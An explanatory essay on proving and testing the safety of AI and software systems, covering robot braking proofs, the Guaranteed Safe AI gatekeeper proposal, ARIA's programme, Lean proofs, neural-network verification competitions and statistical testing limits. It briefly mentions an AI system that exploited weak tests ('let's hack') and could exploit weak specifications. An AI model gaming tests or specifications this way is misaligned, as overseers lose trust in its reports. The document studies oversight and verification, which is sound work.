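Suppose the owner of a warehouse wants a robot that carries goods between shelves and never strikes a person. Let d(t) be the distance from the robot to the nearest person at time t, and v(t) the robot's speed. The property is then

for every time t, if d(t) = 0 then v(t) = 0

The property requires the robot to be stationary whenever it is touching somebody. It still allows people to walk into the robot while it stands still, which the owner might accept. It does not cover goods that fall off the robot onto someone's foot, and a robot that never moved would satisfy it. Validation should reveal such gaps, and the owner can then add further properties, such as a minimum number of deliveries.

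To prove the property, engineers have to model everything that affects whether the robot stops in time. Say it travels at up to v = 2 metres per second, takes up to r = 0.2 seconds to notice someone and start braking, and then loses at least b = 2 metres per second of speed every second. People walk in any direction at up to u = 1.6 metres per second. The sensors detect everyone nearby and measure distances to within e = 0.1 metres. The robot must then respond to anyone within

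D = vr + v²/2b + u(r + v/b) + e

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the third is the distance a person can walk in that time. With these numbers, D = 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.92 + 0.1 = 3.42 metres. If the robot brakes whenever its sensors detect someone within 3.42 metres, and starts moving only when nobody is that close, it will be stationary by the time anyone can reach it. Like the proof about the daily cap, this argument covers infinitely many cases, because it holds for every path a person might take. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies formal proof to the same kind of problem.

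If any assumption is false, the robot can hit someone. The table shows how fast it could be moving if only one is false.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Robot's speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| People move at up to 1.6 m/s | A worker runs towards the robot at 4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| The robot loses at least 2 m/s of speed every second | A wet floor halves its braking | 1.2 m/s |
| The robot starts braking within 0.2 seconds | Its computer is busy and takes a second | 2.0 m/s |
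| The sensors detect everyone nearby | A worker steps out from behind a shelf, 1 metre away | 1.8 m/s |

Engineers can weaken an assumption, but doing so creates other problems. To allow for runners, the robot would have to brake for anyone within 6.3 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. Seshia and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with city traffic. If the model of the environment allows too wide a range of behaviour, verification software reports many failures that could never happen.

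The assumption about sensors is the hardest to check. A robot that recognises people probably uses a neural network, and nobody can define what a person looks like in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than of its learned parts. The property above does this, since it is stated in terms of distance and speed, but the proof still needs an assumption about what the network detects. The engineers could avoid the network by using a laser scanner and making the robot brake for any object that is not on its map. The robot would often stop for stray boxes, but checking that a scanner detects solid objects is much easier than checking that a network recognises people.

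*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that it may be practical to prove a weaker claim, that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For a robot that must brake when someone comes within 3.42 metres, this would mean proving that it brakes whenever its sensors report someone within that distance. The claim would remain true even if the sensors missed a worker and the robot ran into her.

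Seshia and colleagues also suggest that a system monitor its own assumptions while it runs. The robot could measure its braking every time it stops. If the braking had fallen by half, it could reduce its top speed to 1.2 metres per second, at which 3.42 metres is still enough. Monitoring cannot help the worker behind the shelf, because the assumption has already failed by the time the robot sees her.

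### What Rice's theorem rules out

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. His theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Engineers therefore cannot replace a separate proof for each system with one program that checks all the others.

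No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever break the daily cap of £100,000. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q without access to any money and then pays out £100,001. The new program breaks the cap if Q finishes and pays nothing if Q runs forever. By checking the new program, the checker could therefore tell whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

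The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the one about the payments system. It also allows a checker that is right whenever it answers yes or no but sometimes answers "don't know". A bank could refuse to run any program its checker had not approved. This would exclude some harmless programs, but engineers could learn to write programs the checker can handle.

Rice's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle check them all, though even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output and so always finishes. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that settles questions about a single output, although existing algorithms are slow on large networks. An agent that can write and run its own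 programs with no time limit is closer to the case Rice considered.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, propose applying this kind of claim to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

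In one version of the proposal, the AI sends a gatekeeper a proposed action and a proof that the action is safe, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The AI could be completely opaque, since the gatekeeper checks only the proof. This would give people some control over a system they do not understand, but they would have to understand the world model and the specification instead.

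Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports relying on theory as well as tests. It offers weaker support for formal proof, because bridge builders also allow generous margins for whatever their theory leaves out.

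The guarantee can be no better than the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each period, a plan that is provably safe for n periods according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the assumptions about the warehouse robot have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any minute, the proof guarantees a probability of at least 99% that the robot will not strike anyone during a 16-hour day. Over a year of 300 such days, the guaranteed probability falls to 6%. The true probability is surely much higher, since most wet patches have nobody standing beyond them, but the proof cannot show how much higher.

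Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties such as avoiding collisions, but harm is far more difficult to specify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a world model that covered what happens to people who follow the advice. Even then, people would disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody had been harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would take a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which interpretability researchers do not have.

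### The critics and their answers

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and called the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial. The main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that the worst dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model well enough.

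One disputed example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will never make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling the biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on the state of the cells it meets.

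Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered in the discussion below Ammann's reply that a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those. The machine would then not have to predict anything. Like replacing the robot's neural network with a laser scanner, this substitutes a property that is easy to check for one that is not. It is a good answer for DNA machines, though the board must still judge which sequences are safe, and scientists who need a new sequence will have to wait for approval.

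Ammann answers more generally that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Similarly, the robot's model of people includes a maximum walking speed but doesn't predict where they will go. One commenter asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology, for example to prove that an AI system will not manipulate people. Nobody knows of a psychological equivalent of a maximum walking speed. A model loose enough to be true of everyone might have to allow that almost any message could lead somebody to do something dangerous, and the gatekeeper would then block almost every message.

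Some of the criticism is less convincing. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a programme based on the proposal, points out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Monitoring a system in use can still be useful, although Hatfield-Dodds considers it pointless if people believe they have a guarantee. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and monitoring can show when one of them has failed, as it can with the robot's brakes.

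He is more persuasive when he complains that advocates switch between different kinds of system. They cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that it is necessary. He called the proposal "vaporware", meaning software that somebody has announced but not produced, and asked for a demonstration.

### What ARIA's programme has achieved

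Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that leading AI models could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

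Much of the plan has since changed. Dalrymple, then running the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had cancelled its machine-learning strand. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

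The programme now concentrates on using AI to verify software. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* announces eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The team is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA still describes demonstrating guarantees in a critical system as a future goal, and the programme ends in late 2027.

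ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and has not said that the original goal was impossible. But the programme has moved towards what its critics thought feasible, since software is a closed system that engineers can describe exactly. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

### When AI writes the proofs

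Software verification used to be limited mainly by the work of finding proofs. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published by SoTA Letters, reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. The letter also cites a 2025 test in which general AI models received more than 12,000 specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82%, 44% or 27% of the tasks, depending on the proof language.

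Lean, one widely used language for such proofs, has a small program called a kernel that checks every step. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, or even read the proof, which can be too long for anyone to read. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem runs to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits also found a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have written a fix. This doesn't cast much doubt on the long proof, which people can check again with other kernels. Lean (2026) lists several that programmers have written independently.

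An AI system has also rewritten zlib, a program for compressing files that is on nearly every computer, and proved in Lean that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x within a size limit. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author bombarded the new version with unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, according to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, the program's own code had no memory errors. The two bugs that did turn up were both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs programs written in Lean. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked, just as the proof about the daily cap assumed that loans arrived one at a time.

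The theorem also does not establish that the AI's version compresses files, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version passed zlib's usual tests as well, so it presumably does compress them. Dalrymple argues that it is much harder for AI systems to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An AI system could still exploit a weak specification, as the one that wrote "let's hack" exploited weak tests.

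In autumn 2026, OpenAI submitted a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee that reviewed the proof, write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether it is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. Its first formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

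In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A committee reviewing a specification for a chatbot would have no standard definition of harm to compare it with.

AI may make these parts of the work easier too. It can draft specifications, search for cases where they give absurd results, and propose world models for experts to correct. But even if AI writes the program, the proof and the specification, people still have to read the specification and decide whether it is what they want. An AI system could probably prove the claim about the warehouse robot in seconds. Somebody would still have to measure how well the robot brakes on a wet floor, and the owner would have to decide whether trapping a worker in a corner without touching her counts as harm.

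## Proving properties of a neural network

The proof about the warehouse robot assumed that its sensors detect everyone nearby. If a neural network does the detecting, engineers may want to prove something about the network as well. They can do this even if nobody knows what the network's parts mean, because the network is an exact formula once training has fixed its parameters. But even a network with two inputs can receive infinitely many pairs of numbers, so the proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once.

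### Bounds and cases

Much of the research concerns networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with two inputs, two units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer wants to prove that y is always below 0.3. She could try a thousand pairs of inputs and never see an output above 0.2, but this would not prove that y stays below 0.3 for the pairs she didn't try.

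The simplest kind of proof is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each step from the ranges before it. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least −0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ has the same range as h₁. The output y is therefore at most 0.4.

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) explains that an approximation like this is sound if it includes every value that can occur. A sound upper bound below 0.3 would have proved the property, but a bound of 0.4 neither proves nor disproves it. The bound is too high because h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.6, so they can't both reach 0.2 at once. The calculation misses this because it treats the two units separately, ignoring the input they share.

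Case splitting preserves that fact. A unit is active if it passes its number on and inactive if it outputs zero. Once the engineer fixes which units are active, y becomes a simple sum with no ReLUs, which she can maximise by hand.

| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
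| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 0.2 |

Every possible pair of inputs falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 0.2.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, because it may be active or inactive in each existing case. A network with n units can therefore have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Verification software avoids most of these cases by combining the two methods. Bounds often show that a unit cannot switch. If x₁ were always at least 0.5 and x₂ always at most 0.5, for example, x₁ − x₂ could not be negative, and the software could skip the case where h₁ is inactive.

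Better bounds also help. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. If the engineer puts this line in place of both units, x₂ cancels out and leaves

y ≤ x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3

This is lower than 0.4 but still slightly too high to prove that y is below 0.3. If she then cuts the range of x₂ in half at 0.5 and draws new lines for each half, the bound falls to about 0.27 in both. The proof then needs two cases instead of four. The best current software similarly calculates bounds, splits where they are too loose, and recalculates.

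### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table using less than three megabytes.

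Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a network.

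The program Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. It lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits that unit into two cases only after five attempts. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

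One property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a set limit. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours altogether and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise carrying on in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead.

Reluplex found violations of two other properties. In one case the network's output differed from the original table, an error that had also turned up in simulations and that the developers planned to correct by retraining. In the other, 35 networks sometimes rated carrying on as the worst option even though the other aircraft was distant. The engineers judged this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The property itself was wrong, and validation would ideally have caught the mistake.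 Even when a property of the advice is proved, showing that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision requires a further proof about how aircraft move.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network on it once confirms the violation. Proving that no such input exists can take far longer.

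The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or C", and the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

gives 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. A network can calculate this for every condition and add up the results. If there are 50 conditions, asking whether the output can reach 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Software that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

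The result concerns the hardest networks anyone could build, and properties of trained networks may be much easier to prove. By 2026, three programs could settle all 186 questions in a standard set about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The original attempts at some of these questions took days or never finished.

### What software could verify in 2026

Those figures come from an annual competition in which teams run their verification software on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 programs, which attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers had created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's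 programming agent. Interest is growing, with eleven teams submitting programs, up from eight in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Same class for variants of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
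| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after a tiny change to any pixels | 123 of 200 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Classifying images into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

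The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of parameters. The small transformers were harder to verify than a network about 2,000 times their size, partly because the people who set the problems had removed those that simple methods could solve. Transformers also contain attention layers, which are harder to bound than a ReLU because they multiply activations together.

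Language models are also transformers, but one with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the table and 900,000 times the size of the table's largest image-classifying transformer. That benchmark's designers also made their transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one type of calculation with a simpler one. These networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses methods from large-model training to divide verification work among processors, which may let verifiers handle bigger networks.

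The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small transformers, while no other program proved more than 123. ACT may have been better at these problems, or some of its proofs may have been false. The results don't show which, because a false proof is most likely to be discovered when another program finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had left out the images for which they could find one.

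Other benchmarks are meant to catch such mistakes. One uses 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require programs to produce proofs that others can check, as proof languages such as Lean already do.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at each step, and different computers may round differently. A network can therefore violate a proven property in use when an output is very close to the limit. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, if they can bound the rounding error.

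### What the proofs usually cover

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For an image x and a maximum change ε, the property is

for every image x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x)

In the small-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof covers every combination of changes of up to this size to the image's 3,072 colour values. It does not cover any other photograph, including one of the same object from a new angle. It also does not show that the label is right, since a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust.

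Even this limited guarantee can mean lower accuracy. Among networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as the state of the art for provable robustness, one classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly and was provably robust to changes of two brightness steps on 66.0%, counting only images it classified correctly. A network of the same design, trained to withstand eight steps, scored 57.2% and 35.5%. Developers who want stronger proofs may thus have to accept a network that makes more mistakes. The percentages also describe a fixed set of test images, so new images will need their own checks.

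According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most work in the field until then concerned this kind of robustness for images. Other properties limit a network's output. The competition includes networks that propose settings for a power grid, and entrants must determine whether any proposal exceeds the grid's limits by more than a set amount. It also includes very small networks for control systems, with up to 4,000 parameters, whose properties must hold in every state within set bounds. These properties cover far more than the neighbourhood of one example, and the winner settled all 12.

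A bank could use a proof of this type. It might want to know that one more missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk of default:

for all applicants x and x′, if x′ differs from x only by one more missed payment, then p(x′) ≥ p(x)

This proof is harder because it has to compare two runs of the same network. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove a similar property, involving two copies of a network, only for small networks. But a lending network with a few dozen inputs may also be small, and the competition's new format for properties can express such comparisons. If the proof succeeded, the bank would know one useful fact about every possible applicant without understanding the network, but it would not know whether the network's estimates were accurate.

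### Why safe advice has no comparable formula

Whether a chatbot gives safe advice depends on the people who follow the advice as well as on the network's output. Text also lacks a good equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Adding "not" to a question can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if every word is different. A proof that small changes of wording never alter the answer might therefore establish an undesirable property, since some of those changes should alter it.

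The competition comes closest to this problem with its two sentence classifiers. One was trained on questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other on medical queries. To set a verification problem, researchers wrote variants of a sentence and used a language model to convert each into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box containing all the points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

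The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither result applies directly to language. A box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample might never occur. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also leaves out the language model that produces the 30 numbers and the chatbot that would answer the question. The researchers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems, which is sensible as long as people understand that the chatbot itself has not been verified.

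*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a provable limit on the probability that a language model produces an unsafe output. It notes that earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour in these models offered no guarantee of accuracy. A sound limit would be an improvement, though somebody would still have to define which outputs count as unsafe.

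### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The verifiers in the competition mostly ignore what a network's parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined whether knowing how a network works makes it easier to verify. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

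The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others use the same mechanism. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a single 40 alongside three 39s gets slightly more than half of the attention.

They used this account to write proofs of a minimum accuracy. The proofs are all valid but differ in how much calculation they need and how high a minimum they establish.

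| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining bounds more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |

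The second proof works because, if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on a more complicated one. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, the simpler inputs also end in 9 and have 40 as their largest number, but contain at most one other number, either 5 or 12. Many complicated inputs share the same simpler ones, so the proof has much less to check. It needs about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

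Running every input was possible only because each input contained just four numbers. With ten, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, and a proof would have to use some knowledge of the network's structure. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues devised, those that relied on more understanding of the network tended to give shorter proofs. Shorter proofs usually established a lower minimum, because the account of the mechanism was only approximately true. For proofs of the same length, the minimum tended to be higher when the network matched the account more closely. This relationship was moderate, with the closeness of the match accounting for 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

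The proofs lose accuracy because they must allow for the worst case in anything the account leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +1 or −1. If the errors are independent and both signs are equally likely, they will largely cancel, typically leaving a total of about 10 in size. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, this allowance for error carries over from one layer to the next, where it can grow again.

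This happened even in a network with one layer. Part of the attention calculation multiplies four tables of parameters together, and a simplified version of the product was nearly exact. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude too high, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

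Researchers can also use the method to grade explanations of a mechanism, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for this reason and cites later papers on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Proving properties of language models is much harder. The networks in the 2024 study had one layer and a task with an exact right answer, and their mechanism was simple enough to describe in a sentence. Anthropic's reconstruction of Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out part of what the model does. A proof based on it would have to assume the missing part takes the most damaging values possible, and would almost certainly guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst possible ones. This would produce a reasoned estimate of how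 well the network performs rather than a proof.

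## How much assurance tests can give

A bank can test its lending agent even if it cannot prove anything about the language model inside. Suppose the bank has told the agent never to approve a loan without proof of income. Staff can send the agent invented applications that lack this proof and count how many it approves. If it approves none, they have some evidence of how often it breaks the rule, and a short calculation shows how limited that evidence is.

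### The 3/p rule

If the agent wrongly approves a fraction p of these applications, the chance that it refuses n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 times would pass a test of 100 applications 90% of the time, so passing that test would mean little. It would pass a test of 1,000 applications 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the bank needs a test long enough that an agent with a rate of p would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

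(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 applications.

If the agent makes one mistake during the test, the bank needs about 4,700 applications to reach the same conclusion, and after two mistakes it needs about 6,300. The bank also can't repair the agent during the test, because a repaired agent is a different system. An agent that makes no mistakes in the test can still do harm afterwards. If 100,000 people a year apply without proof of income, an agent with an error rate just under one in 1,000 could approve nearly 100 of them.

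The 95% is the chance that the test catches a bad agent, which is different from the chance that this agent is a good one. If ten out of 1,000 agents never break the rule and the rest break it once in 1,000 times, all ten good agents will pass the test, but so will about 50 of the others. An agent that passes is therefore still probably a bad one.

### One failure in a billion hours

The same rule applies to running time. Civil aviation regulators have long required that some critical equipment cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. To demonstrate this rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without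 a failure, which would take 342,000 years with one copy or 342 years with 1,000 copies running side by side.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that worked. They first considered repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reduce the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, and finding the last of them would take some 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to be repaired early, and the rest are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused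 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority answer. If each version fails one time in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult cases. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

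Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight-control computer that takes ten inputs a second would need over a million years of tests to meet their standard. A system that acts once a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Loan decisions are closer to the second case, but somebody must also judge whether each answer is right. It is easy to see that the agent approved a loan without proof of income, but it may take years to find out whether it was right to refuse a particular borrower.

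Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, by asking how long a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will continue to do so. For someone who knows nothing else about it,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If nothing else is known about a system, 1,000 hours without a failure give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. People usually know more than this, such as how the developers worked, but it helps less than they might hope. If a method has produced ten reliable systems in ten attempts, a similar calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of producing another. That is enough for most purposes but far below the confidence aviation requires.

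In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion. Cheap computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of use, so the doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and whether the software that marked the results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

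Proof and testing can support each other. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a small program has no faults, because they have proved it correct, and tests suggest that if they are wrong it fails at most once in 10,000 uses. The chance of failure per use is then at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would have taken three million tests without a failure. No one has grounds to be 99% sure that a large language model is free of faults, so its developers have to rely much more on tests.

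### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best example of a learned system with a long public record. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they were safe. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

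That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate, or showing a modest improvement on human drivers, takes much longer. Answering the same questions about injuries takes far fewer miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
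|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

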